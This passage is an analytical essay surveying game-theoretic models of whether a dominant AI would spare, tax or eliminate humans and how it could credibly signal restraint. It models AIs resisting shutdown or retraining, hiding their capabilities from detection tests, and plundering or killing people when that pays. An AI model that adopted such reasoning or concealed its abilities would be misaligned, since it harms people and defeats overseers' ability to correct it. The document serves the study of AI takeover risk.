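Some promises need no enforcement, because the promiser gains by keeping them. In the scoring example, an AI that wins unresisted gets 100 if it eliminates people and 99 if it spares them. Suppose people go on doing work worth two points to the AI, which has no other way to get that work done. Eliminating them would then bring only 98, so the AI would spare them even if it didn't care about them or about keeping its word.

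An AI's promise to spare humans is binding while it needs their labor, because it would lose by breaking the promise. People can't determine an AI's goals with any confidence, but they can check whether it still needs them by finding out who runs the power stations, who repairs the chip factories and whether machines could take over the work.

### From punishment to taxation

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) asks what would restrain an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. His AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which it can either buy from the people who own it or steal. Thompson starts with conditions that favour people and then removes their advantages one at a time.

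At the start, people have a government that can punish theft, for instance by fining the AI or capping its electricity. The AI would most like to steal without being punished, but it would rather trade than steal and be punished. It therefore trades if it expects the government to act, and the government will act when punishing the theft harms people less than tolerating it. A society may leave small thefts by an AI unpunished for the same reason that it tolerates some petty crime. No punishment could harm people more than extinction, so they would have reason to punish any attempt to exterminate them. But they would have to catch the AI preparing for it, because nobody could punish it afterwards.

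Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong for any government but is surrounded by equally strong AIs that control other territories. If the local AI takes everything, people permanently move part of their production to a rival that takes less. The AI can prevent this by skimming, which means taking little enough that people prefer to stay. Thompson acknowledges that this protection fails if the AIs collude. It also depends on people being alive to leave, so it does much more to restrain an AI that wants their output than one that wants them gone.

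Thompson next removes the rivals, so people face a single dominant AI and have nowhere else to go. Following the economist Mancur Olson, he argues that a ruler in this position has an "encompassing interest" in its subjects, because its future income depends on their prosperity. The AI can plunder them once or tax them every year. Let *S* be its income in the year it plunders, *T* its yearly income from a tax light enough that people keep producing, and *s* its yearly income after a plunder, when people no longer bother to produce much. Thompson assumes that *S* > *T* > *s*.

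The AI's choice depends on its *discount factor* δ, the value today of one unit of income that will arrive next year. δ lies between 0 and 1, and a patient AI has a δ close to 1. Taxing for ever is worth *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − δ). Plundering is worth *S* now and *s* in every later year. Taxing is at least as good when

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

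δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is what the AI gains this year by plundering instead of taxing. If *S* is 10, *T* is 4 and *s* is 1, the condition becomes 9δ ≥ 6, so δ must be at least 0.67. An AI with a δ of 0.8 values taxation at 20 and plunder at 14, so it taxes. An AI with a δ of 0.5 values them at 8 and 11, so it plunders. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals taxes or plunders.

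Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But δ also depends on how fast the AI can grow. If it can invest what it steals and grow by 50 per cent a year, one unit today becomes one and a half next year, so a unit next year is worth only 0.67 of a unit now. Even with no preference for earlier income over later, it would be on the borderline between sparing humans and plundering. If it grew any faster, it would plunder unless human output was also growing quickly.

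A taxing AI might also want to limit how much it can take. People who fear confiscation produce less, and Thompson notes that human rulers have sometimes limited their own powers to encourage their subjects to invest. An AI could do so with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share. Without this incentive, an AI that has already won would have little reason to make a binding promise.

This reasoning does not guarantee that the people spared would have good lives. Thompson applies it to slavery and concludes that a patient owner would feed, heal and educate its slaves if that raised their output. The reasoning also covers only people who produce more than they use, since an AI that cared only about income would have no reason to spare the rest.

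In Thompson's last and bleakest model, the AI has one chance to take from people and no stake in their future. People respond by producing only enough to live on. Robbing them would then bring in so little that the AI would do better to ignore them and spend the effort elsewhere. If it wants a large supply of zinc, it has to pay people before they produce it. It will pay if β ≥ *I*/*E*, where *E* is its gain from the trade, *I* is what it gets by ignoring people and β is its discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery. If the trade is worth 5 and ignoring people is worth 4, β must be at least 0.8. Thompson takes the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

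In this model, the AI pays people first and has to trust them to deliver. They deliver because the AI would otherwise seize what little they have. For this bargain to arise, billions of people would have to hold back production together, although each of them might gain by producing anyway. The AI must also be unable to force them to work, and it must want nothing else they have, though even the poorest farmers occupy land.

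Thompson concludes that unrestrained plunder requires three failures at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

### When people are worth less than the land they live on

All four models assume that the AI wants something which people will produce and which it can't get more cheaply without them. Suppose instead that the AI could clear people away and put its own machines on the same land, with the same minerals and sunlight. Call its yearly income from doing that *R*. In Thompson's condition *R* takes the place of *s*, so taxing is better only when

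δ(*S* − *R*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* still at 10 and *T* at 4, the patience that protects people rises quickly with *R*:

| Yearly income without people (*R*) | Lowest δ at which the AI prefers to tax |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 or more | None |

Once the AI earns as much without people as it does by taxing them, sparing them would serve its ends only if δ were 1 or more, which is impossible. If it earns more without them, greater patience increases the advantage of removing them. For example, if *R* is 6, an AI with a δ of 0.8 values removing people at 34 and taxing them at 20. With a δ of 0.99, the values are 604 and 400, so the advantage of removing them grows from 14 to 204.

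People who can fight back do better, but only against an impatient AI. Suppose that removing them would do the AI a one-off 20 in war damage. The AI is then better off taxing them as long as δ is below 0.875. A more patient AI would accept the damage because it will enjoy the extra income for longer. Thompson's long-lived, backed-up superintelligence would be patient enough to do this.

Whether *R* could exceed *T* depends partly on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Thompson uses it to explain why an AI might leave zinc to people, because its own thinking may be worth more on harder problems, such as interstellar engineering. The principle shows that trading with people is better for the AI than leaving them alone, but not that it is better than taking what they live on. For example, a village whose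 work is worth 4 a year to the AI might occupy land on which machines could earn 6.

An AI might also kill people who were profitable to tax because it feared them. Suppose it earns 100 a year from everything else it does, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that people build a rival AI that takes it all. The expected loss in the first year alone is 5, more than the 4 that the tax brings in. Policing people might be cheaper than killing them, but the AI would then have to deduct the cost of policing from the tax.

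Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI in his conclusion. He points out that it would have little reason to steal, though its pollution might still do people great harm. He suggests that people could pay it to pollute less, and would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. But an AI that needs nothing from people would have little use for the payment.

### Two kinds of leverage

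*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models the AI's need for people as something that can change. Humanity and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI's *independence*, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. An AI with a θ of 0 can produce nothing alone, and one with a θ of 1 doesn't need people. To work at full productivity, the AI must leave people at least a share *x̄*, which keeps their labour and institutions going. The parameter γ is the damage people could do if bargaining broke down, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources.

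Mohseni's benchmark is whether people end up as well off as they were before AI, which requires them to have a share *x*ₕ of the resources. In his calculations, *x*ₕ is 1 divided by the factor by which AI has raised the productivity of resources in human hands. If AI makes those resources ten times as productive, people need a tenth of the total. Survival might require far less, so people could fall short of his benchmark and still be alive.

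His main theorem concerns an AI that cares nothing for people. Leaving damage aside, some division makes both sides better off than they would be without each other if and only if

θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ).

If an AI can produce a fraction θ of its output without people, their cooperation adds only the remaining 1 − θ, and the AI won't give up more than that to get it. If people need a tenth of the output to survive, and providing it uses up no more than that tenth, an AI that is 80 per cent independent (θ = 0.8) gains enough from their cooperation to support them. At 95 per cent, cooperation adds only a twentieth of the output, which is less than people need.

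The threat of damage adds to what the AI will concede. It will accept a division that leaves people as well off as before only if

*x*ₕ < 1 − θ + γ.

The AI that is 95 per cent independent would accept a human share of a tenth after all if people could destroy a tenth of its potential output, because 0.05 + 0.1 is more than 0.1. A fully independent AI would accept only if the human share, *x*ₕ, were less than γ, the fraction of its potential output that people could destroy, because damage would be their only leverage.

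The AI's capability does not appear in the first condition because an AI that becomes a thousand times more productive gains a thousand times more both from working with people and from working without them. In the model, then, an AI could become extremely capable without threatening the arrangement, provided it still needed human help. But the theorem shows only that a good enough division exists. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would pay people just enough to keep them working or what they could get by refusing, whichever was more, which resembles Thompson's tax.

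Mohseni assumes, without deriving it from the model, that both kinds of leverage fade as AI becomes more capable. He expects θ to rise because AI may learn to do all human work while robots take over the supply chain for computing. He allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing, as some economists have argued, in which case θ need not reach 1. He expects γ to fall because it measures damage relative to the AI's output. If people can destroy 10 units, γ is 0.1 when the AI produces 100 units and 0.001 when it produces 10,000. However, sabotage might do more damage as the system grows larger and more intricate.

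The fading matters less for survival than for Mohseni's benchmark. People who need a tenth of the resources to live as well as before lose that protection against a fully independent AI once γ falls below 0.1. But if leaving people alive takes only a billionth of the resources, a γ slightly above a billionth makes sparing them the AI's better choice. People could become much poorer than before AI and still have enough leverage to stay alive, provided they kept that leverage after surrendering.

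Mohseni considers the objection that very unequal partnerships can last a long time, like the one between cells and the mitochondria that supply them with energy. He replies that they last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do an essential job they had done. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. An AI that kept people as livestock would technically be keeping a promise of survival, but probably not in the way that the people who accepted the promise had expected.

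Some people also have more leverage than others. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A group has leverage when it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. In one of his computed examples, a small elite that controls such a resource stays above its benchmark until the AI is nearly independent, while everyone else needs the AI's goodwill much earlier. The AI's dependence on people is therefore a poor guarantee for humanity as a whole. An AI that needed a hundred thousand engineers and miners could truthfully promise to spare them and still have no use for the other eight billion people.

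### Knowing when the need has ended

People who rely on the AI's need for them have to know when that need ends. In a two-period version of Mohseni's model, people can halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI and keep their present terms. They halt it when they expect worse terms afterwards, even if both sides could have gained by continuing. This is the power-shift problem again, and a promise that bound the AI in advance would solve it. Mohseni thinks people are most likely to get such a promise while they can still stop the AI, since any later promise would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

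In his worked example, an AI that cares moderately about people makes them more inclined to halt, rather than less. Such an AI gives people better terms at the start, so they have more to lose if the transition goes badly. They stop halting only when the AI's care is nearly complete.

The right moment to halt depends on how capable the AI has become, and Mohseni finds that a capable AI has reason to hide this. Suppose tests detect concealment with probability η, and being allowed to continue is worth *V* to the AI. If highly capable AIs are not too common, and people would stop any they recognised, such an AI will hide its abilities whenever the loss from hiding them is less than (1 − η)*V*. For example, if tests detect 30 per cent of concealments and continuing is worth 10, the AI will accept a loss of up to 7 to hide its abilities. This also applies to well-meaning AIs, so concealment is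 not evidence of bad intent.

Mohseni therefore recommends watching how far AI systems depend on people as well as how capable they are. Dependence is probably the more practical thing to track, because a factory that can build and repair its own robots is harder to hide than an untested skill. But an AI could postpone building such factories until it had designed them and could put them up quickly, and until then people would still see themselves running everything.

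### Giving AIs something to lose

If people are safer when AIs need them, they could try to make AIs need them more. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Salib is a legal scholar, and Goldstein is the philosopher who applied the bargaining model of war to AI.

Salib and Goldstein begin with current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. The company will want to switch off or retrain an AI that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals if it could have one that shares 80 per cent. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, and governments may then join the effort to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would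 be better off if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

Salib and Goldstein also reject two seemingly direct solutions. A legal right not to be shut down would fail because people couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AIs became more capable. Such a right is also close to zero-sum, since it helps AIs only by taking something from people. The other solution is a contract in which each side agrees not to destroy the other. They point out that no ordinary court could enforce a contract on that scale, and that after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. An AI's promise to let humans survive has the same enforcement problem.

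Courts can enforce many small contracts. People might give an AI computing power to use for its own goals, and the AI might give them a cure for a deadly cancer. Both sides gain from each deal, and the prospect of more deals gives each a reason not to destroy the other. Suppose trade with people is worth 1 a year to an AI with a discount factor δ of 0.95. All future trade is then worth 20 to the AI, so it would not destroy people for a one-off gain of 10. The AI also needs property rights, because contracts are worthless to it if it can't keep what it earns. Property makes punishment possible too, since an AI with wealth has something to lose.

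This protection shrinks as the AI's trade with people becomes less valuable to it. If the AI learns to make nine-tenths of what it used to buy, the same stream is worth 2, less than the gain of 10 from betrayal. Mohseni argues more generally that legal rights support trade only while trade is worth more to the AI than betrayal, and that its gains from trading with people fall to zero as it stops depending on them. A law could still protect people at that point if something enforced it. He argues that the enforcer would have to be another AI, whose care for people would then matter, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which he regards as a form of alignment.

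Salib and Goldstein concede much of this. Their proposal is for AIs of roughly human ability, give or take a wide margin. They accept that a system strong enough to overpower humanity reliably "may simply not need anything from humans". But they think comparative advantage could give even some superintelligent AIs reason to trade with humans for a long time. They may be right about how long people will have something to sell, but the village example shows that having something to sell is not always enough.

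They also discuss the worry that AIs would use their earnings to become more powerful, and argue that wherever the rights had any effect, the expected effect would be good. It is hard to be so confident about the effect on AIs' independence, because an AI that can own property can buy the mines, robots and power stations that would let it do without its customers. Trade could give both sides a reason for peace now but shorten how long that reason lasts.

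Their proposal has to be in place before a conflict starts, because an AI that is demanding surrender can hardly point to the courts as its guarantee. The proposal is better understood as a way to make such a demand less likely.

### The low price of leaving the Earth alone

A different argument for expecting people to survive doesn't require them to be useful. The solar system is huge, the Earth is a speck in it, and an AI that could use all the rest would hardly miss it. The share is easy to calculate. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with area π*r*², where *r* is its radius of about 6,400 kilometres. At the Earth's distance, *d*, of about 150 million kilometres, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with area 4π*d*². The Earth's share is therefore

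*r*²/(4*d*²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap for the Earth would give up that much of its energy. This is near the top of the range that Paul Christiano guessed for the resource gain from killing humans.

Yudkowsky replies that an AI would still need a reason to spare people, even if doing so took very little. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and gave up the same share of it would lose less than a four-hundredth of a cent. She would never notice the loss, but that gives her no reason to mail the money to a random address. Similarly, an AI with no interest in people would gain slightly more energy by closing the gap and would have no reason to leave it open. Mohseni makes the same point about economic growth, which reduces the share of resources needed to satisfy people but gives an indifferent AI no reason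 to satisfy them.

As with keeping a deal, though, the less an AI would give up by sparing humans, the weaker the reason it needs to do so. It might still want a few human skills, fear a little sabotage, or worry about its standing with other AIs. Christiano has argued that it might also care slightly about what happens to people, and Greenblatt thought this could be enough to protect them from industrial expansion.

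Mohseni's model gives a way to ask how slight the care could be. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the weight that the AI puts on people's welfare, and 1 − α the weight it puts on its own goal. Count human survival as worth 1 and extinction as worth 0, and let κ be how much the Sun's whole output would add to the AI's own goal on the same scale. Sparing the Earth means giving up a fraction *x* of that output, so the AI spares it when α ≥ (1 − α)κ*x*, or

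α ≥ κ*x*/(1 + κ*x*).

If κ is 1, a weight of less than a billionth is enough. If κ is a billion, the AI needs a weight of about 0.31, and if κ is a trillion, 0.998. These numbers depend on the choice of scale, as Mohseni warns about his own, but they show that the disagreement is about how large κ can get. If the AI's appetite has a limit, κ has a limit too, and slight care can be enough. If every extra unit of energy counts as much as the last and the AI keeps finding better uses for it, its own goal will eventually outweigh any fixed amount of care. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals, and he accepts that it could be false. Yudkowsky doubts that AI companies would settle for a system with modest ambitions, because a more driven one would earn them more.

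An AI's care could also be aimed at slightly the wrong thing. Training might teach it to value something measurable that usually accompanies human welfare, such as reported satisfaction. Mohseni calculates that if the AI's target tracks real welfare with fidelity ψ, a care of α has the effect of only αψ/(1 − α + αψ). When α is 0.5 and ψ is 0.1, that is about 0.09. The AI might even prefer to replace people with something that scored better on its measure, which would make its care a danger to them.

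If there are many AIs, slight care might not last either. In another part of the model, variants of an AI grow in proportion to the resources they keep, so a variant that leaves people a share *x*ₐ grows more slowly than one that leaves them nothing. The selfish variant spreads unless the expected penalty for selfishness (the chance of detection times the fraction of resources it would lose) is at least *x*ₐ. This is a serious problem if the caring variant gives people a tenth of everything. If it gives them only the Earth's share of sunlight, its disadvantage would take roughly two billion generations of AIs to matter. If the AI is racing against rivals, the delay that Christiano expected sparing people to cause is a greater danger.

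An AI that cared about people might not leave them the Earth. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly five-millionths of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Keeping everyone alive in shelters could therefore use much less energy than leaving the biosphere alone, even after allowing for the losses in growing food. But building and supplying shelters would take effort and attention, while leaving the Earth alone would only require the AI to hold back. An AI that liked people just enough to leave them undisturbed might do nothing to help them once its own industry had made the planet uninhabitable.

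## Costly signals of restraint

An AI might have reasons to spare people but be unable to show that it has them, because an AI that planned to eliminate people could claim the same reasons. Economists and political scientists have studied how an honest party can solve this problem by doing something that a dishonest one would lose too much by copying.

### How a signal separates two types

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models an employer who can't tell how productive applicants are until after hiring them. Some applicants produce 1 and others produce 2. Applicants can buy education, which in the model doesn't make them more productive. An amount *y* of education costs a less productive applicant *y* and a more productive one only *y*/2, perhaps because more productive applicants find studying easier.

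Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *m* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement raises an applicant's wage by 1. It costs less productive applicants *m*, so they don't study if *m* is more than 1. It costs more productive applicants *m*/2, so they study if *m* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. If education cost both groups the same, either everyone would study or nobody would, and the employer couldn't tell them apart.

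In Spence's job-market model, employers later find out how productive each worker is and drop any beliefs that turn out to be wrong. People deciding whether to surrender to an AI would decide only once, so they can't learn this way. They have to work out in advance which kinds of AI would be willing to send a given signal.

### Ten points against nine

In the scoring example, people's trust raises a promise-keeper's score from 90 to 99 and an eliminator's from 90 to 100, so the eliminator gains one point more.

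Now suppose an AI of either kind can win that trust by giving up *s* points. If *s* is less than 9, both kinds will do so. If *s* is more than 10, neither will. If *s* is between 9 and 10, only the eliminator will, so giving up 9.5 points would show that an AI is an eliminator. Spence's condition is reversed here, because the type that people want to avoid gains more from being trusted.

This does not depend on the particular numbers. Once people have stood down, an eliminator could spare them and get the same 99 points as a promise-keeper. It kills them only because it gets more that way, so their trust must be worth at least as much to it as to a promise-keeper. If killing everyone increased its resources by only a billionth, their trust would be worth almost the same to both AIs, but a signal equally costly to both still wouldn't distinguish them.

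The argument assumes that both AIs get the same score from a fight. An AI that cared about people would count the deaths in a war as a loss. If a fight were worth only 80 to it, people's trust would be worth 19, and it could distinguish itself from an eliminator with a sacrifice of 12. But this wouldn't necessarily help a promise-keeper, which may mind only breaking its word and not killing people.

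Bayes' rule gives the effect of a signal on what people should believe. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI is a promise-keeper. Suppose also that 95 per cent of promise-keepers would send the signal, and 90 per cent of eliminators. After seeing it, people should put the chance that they are dealing with a promise-keeper at

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.905 ≈ 0.105.

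The signal has raised humans' trust from 10 per cent to 10.5 per cent. If they have a one-in-five chance of surviving a war, they should still fight. More signals of the same kind would add little, because an AI that planned to eliminate humans and had a reason to copy the first signal would usually have the same reason to copy the others.

### Paying now or paying for a breach

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can back their word. They can *sink costs* by paying for something beforehand, such as mobilising troops, or *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, for instance because voters would punish them. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains why honest leaders should prefer to tie their hands. They intend to keep their word, so they never incur the penalty, whereas a sunk cost burdens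 honest and dishonest leaders alike.

The sacrifice of *s* points was a sunk cost. To model tying hands instead, suppose an AI can arrange to lose *L* points if it kills people after they have stood down. A promise-keeper loses nothing by this. An eliminator accepts the arrangement whatever *L* is, because it ends up with at least 99 points, which is better than 90. If *L* is less than 1, it then kills everyone and gets 100 − *L*, which is more than the 99 it would get by sparing them. If *L* is more than 1, it spares them and gets 99.

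People never learn from the arrangement which kind of AI they are dealing with, but they don't need to know if the penalty is large enough. A penalty can protect people only if it falls specifically on elimination, and in this example it must exceed one point.

Something has to impose that penalty on an AI that has already won. Yoder argues that penalties for breaking a promise of restraint are hard to arrange even among states. Voters tend to punish leaders for looking weak, so they may not mind if a leader breaks a promise to a rival. Allies might mind, but they would have much influence only if they mattered to the promiser and could manage without it. A victorious AI would have no voters to punish it and might have no allies.

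A deposit combines the two methods. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) uses the term "reducible costs" for costs that the sender incurs now and recovers only by keeping its word. An AI could in principle deposit something worth more than one point that only living people could return. But if it had kept a copy, or could seize the deposit after winning, it would lose nothing by killing them.

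Quek tested several kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over a piece of territory. They rated how likely it was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. When the signal cost nothing, a little or a lot, the average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | None | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Recovered if the country carries out its threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

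These were threats, not promises of restraint, so the ratings are only a loose guide to how people would respond to an AI. A large sunk cost is reasonable evidence that a country is willing to fight, because an unwilling country would have less reason to incur it. People would be wrong to trust an AI's sacrifice in the same way, since the eliminator has more reason to make one.

### Reassurance between states

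Two states that want peace may arm against each other because neither can tell that the other wants it too. The political scientist Andrew Kydd set out a theory of how they might escape this in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). Reassurance works, he found, if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a version of his model with these payoffs:

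| Outcome | Benign state | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |

Each state knows its own type and believes the other is benign with probability *t*. They play two rounds, and the stakes in the first are a fraction α of the stakes in the second. Kydd looked for conditions in which benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones don't, so that each state knows whether to trust the other in the second.

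Suppose the other state is benign with probability *t* and the first round is worth α times as much as the second. A hostile state that cheats immediately gets 2α if the other is benign and nothing after that, so it expects 2α*t*. If it cooperates first and cheats in the second round, it expects *t*(α + 2) − (1 − *t*)α. Cheating immediately is better when α > 2*t*. By a similar calculation, a benign state will risk cooperating in the first round when α < 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), provided *t* is below one half. For both conditions to hold when *t* is 0.2, the first round has to be worth between 40 and 67 per cent of the second. When *t* is 0.1, the range is 20 to 25 per cent.

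Some range of first-round stakes works at any level of trust, but the range narrows as trust falls. If the stakes are too low, hostile states cooperate so they can cheat later. If they are too high, benign states are afraid to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory and found that cooperation worked best as a signal when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But players cooperated less often than the model predicts, and even the best signals left them quite uncertain about each other. Players who began with less trust also found it harder to build any, although in theory they should only have needed a smaller first round. In *Causes of War* (2024), a survey of formal models, Baliga and Sjöström conclude that costly signals may reduce the danger of two fearful sides attacking each other, but that avoiding it generally takes a binding treaty.

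A truce between people and an AI could serve as a first round. If both kinds of AI had promised to keep it, only the eliminator would have to give up something it wanted, because it would have to pass up chances to strike. But the truce would be followed by a surrender, with every human life at stake. If people put the chance of a promise-keeper at 1 per cent, the stakes in the first round would have to be about 2 per cent of those in the second, or 160 million lives.

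However, a test need not be as dangerous to people as it is tempting to the AI, because the two limits on α serve different purposes. The lower limit keeps a hostile party from pretending to be benign, while the upper limit keeps a benign one from backing out. An ideal test would let the AI gain a great deal by cheating while putting few people at risk, but such a temptation is hard to find. For example, a large stock of advanced chips would be tempting because it would make the AI stronger, but that would also make an AI that stole them more dangerous in the war that followed.

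People also learn little from a truce while the AI is still growing stronger, because an AI that planned to eliminate them would have reason to cooperate until it could win easily. Yoder gives the example of China, which mostly worked within the existing international order in the early 2000s. This did little to reassure American observers, who knew that a hostile China would have done the same while it was rising.

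*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* adds that states need assurances only when war would follow without them, for example because power is shifting. An AI would therefore do most of its reassuring when people can learn least from its good behaviour.

### Five gestures an AI could make

An AI at war with people could make gestures of restraint. Their value depends on whether winning would let the AI recover what it gave up, whether people could see that it had made the sacrifice, and whether an AI that intended to eliminate humanity would do the same.

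Releasing prisoners is the easiest gesture to check, because families can count who comes home. It is also easy to reverse, since an AI that later killed everyone would kill the former prisoners too. The release would set the AI back only by whatever they did for the resistance in the meantime. Releasing engineers who could build a rival AI would be a greater sacrifice, but they would be as dangerous to an AI that meant to keep its promise as to one that meant to kill everyone. The AI's motive might also be unclear. Yoder notes that the receiver of a friendly gesture often can't tell which issue it concerns, and an AI might release prisoners only because guarding them took effort.

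Giving up a weapon comes closer to what people need if the weapon is useful mainly for extermination. An engineered virus that killed everyone and left the machines intact would be of little use to an AI that meant to spare the people who surrendered. Destroying it would make elimination harder without making it harder to spare people. But the AI would still know how to make the virus. If remaking it after the surrender took 0.3 points of effort, an eliminator would get 99.7 by killing everyone, which is still more than 99. It might not need the virus at all once people had disarmed. People could watch the AI burn its stocks, but they couldn't be sure it had no others.

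If the AI published its plans, readers could check what the plans contained but not whether anything was missing. An AI that intended to eliminate humans could easily publish a false plan. A true plan might reveal where the AI kept its backup copies, and people could then find them, which would weaken the AI in a fight. But this would weaken an AI that intended to keep its promise just as much, and once the AI had won, it would no longer need the secrets.

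A delay is different because the AI can never get the lost time back. Suppose it agrees to stop building factories for several years, and each year of waiting takes 2 per cent off the value of its eventual victory. An eliminator would rather wait than fight if the delay were less than about 5.2 years, and a promise-keeper if it were less than about 4.7, so only an eliminator would accept a five-year delay. People could see idle building sites, but they might not notice the AI improving its software. The AI would also bear the loss gradually and could end the delay at any time. In Quek's experiments, costs that a sender had already paid added more to its credibility than costs it would pay over time.

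Destroying its own hardware is perhaps the most impressive signal an AI could send, and inspectors could watch it happen. It would be risky, because people might fight anyway. Suppose the destruction lowers the AI's score for fighting from 90 to 80, and takes one point off its score after a victory because it has to rebuild. If there is a chance *c* that people then stand down, the eliminator can expect 80 + 19*c* and the promise-keeper 80 + 18*c*. The eliminator would therefore destroy its hardware if *c* were above 53 per cent, and the promise-keeper only if *c* were above 56 per cent.

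An AI that disarmed partway would improve people's chances in a war. But people with better chances need more trust in the AI before surrender makes sense, so they might be less willing to give in. Handing over weapons or wealth would raise a similar problem. Any hardware the AI had hidden elsewhere would reduce both its sacrifice and people's gain.

Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found a similar complication in human conflicts. A state that mobilises its army pays for it immediately and also improves its odds if war comes, so mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands. Leaders can sometimes bluff in Slantchev's model, though they never do in Fearon's models, which treat the two effects separately. Most of an AI's gestures would also be mixed, because they would both use up resources and change how well it could fight.

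### When an eliminator might refuse to pay

These calculations apply to an eliminator that can wait for its victory. Some eliminators could not wait, and they might reveal their intentions. Yoder reports that models of reassurance consistently show the greediest states pursuing their aims immediately instead of reassuring anyone, even if that provokes damaging opposition.

Suppose that during a truce an eliminator sees a chance for a surprise attack worth 94 points. If it holds back, there is a probability *b* that people will eventually stand down, which gives it 100 points. Otherwise it fights and gets 90. Holding back is worth 90 + 10*b*, so the eliminator does so if *b* is more than 40 per cent. If waiting reduces the value of the later outcome by 2 per cent, *b* has to be more than 59 per cent. If there is instead a 5 per cent chance that a rival AI will take everything in the meantime,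 *b* has to be about 90 per cent. A promise-keeper that had agreed to the truce would hold back in all these cases, as long as it counted breaking its word as a large enough loss. An AI that let such a chance go by would therefore give people some evidence that it was a promise-keeper rather than an eliminator.

An eliminator could also be unsure that killing everyone would work. If a failed attempt would restart the war on terms that left the AI with only 40 points, it would do better to spare people when the chance of failure was more than one in sixty. An even smaller chance would deter an AI that disliked risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* similarly argues that misaligned but risk-averse AIs still under human control would accept very small payments to cooperate if a rebellion might fail. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports a similar suggestion from the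 philosopher Will MacAskill that a misaligned AI might prefer a deal with humans to an attempt at takeover. But if people gave up their weapons when they surrendered, the AI might no longer face the risk that deterred it.

A signal could matter even if some eliminators would also send it. In the Bayesian example, if only 30 per cent of eliminators would send it, seeing it would raise people's trust from 10 to 26 per cent. If people cared only about survival and had a one-in-five chance of surviving a war, they would then do better to surrender.

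But people could use this kind of evidence only if they knew what the AI had given up. They may never learn that it could have attacked successfully on a particular day, and an AI that wanted their trust would have a motive to exaggerate the chances it had let pass. An impatient promise-keeper would also lose as much from a long delay as an impatient eliminator, so accepting a delay is good evidence only if eliminators are more often impatient, and there is no obvious reason why they should be. The eliminators that passed this test would be those patient enough to wait until people had given up their means of resistance.

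## Commitments in code that others can check

If people could read the program that makes an AI's decisions, they might be able to tell whether the AI would spare them without having to guess its intentions from what it had given up. Game theorists have studied a simple version in which two programs read each other's code before acting. Such programs can cooperate even if they don't trust each other, don't expect to meet again and don't fear punishment from anyone else.

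### Programs that compare their code

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. Defecting always earns one point more than cooperating, so two self-interested players who meet only once will both defect and get nothing.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, described an argument that perfectly rational players should cooperate because each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. The argument only helps players who are sure that they think alike. Howard, and McAfee in a 1984 paper, instead had each player write a program to choose on its behalf, so that each program could check the other's code before choosing. The program they proposed cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

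Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, developed this into a general theory. If both players submit the matching program, each gets 2. If only one does, its program defects and the other player gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by changing its program alone, and Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium*. He also proved that programs like these can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold it down to. Readable code therefore makes many deals possible, but it doesn't select a fair one. An AI could hold people who had surrendered down to almost nothing, so even an enforceable deal might give them very little.

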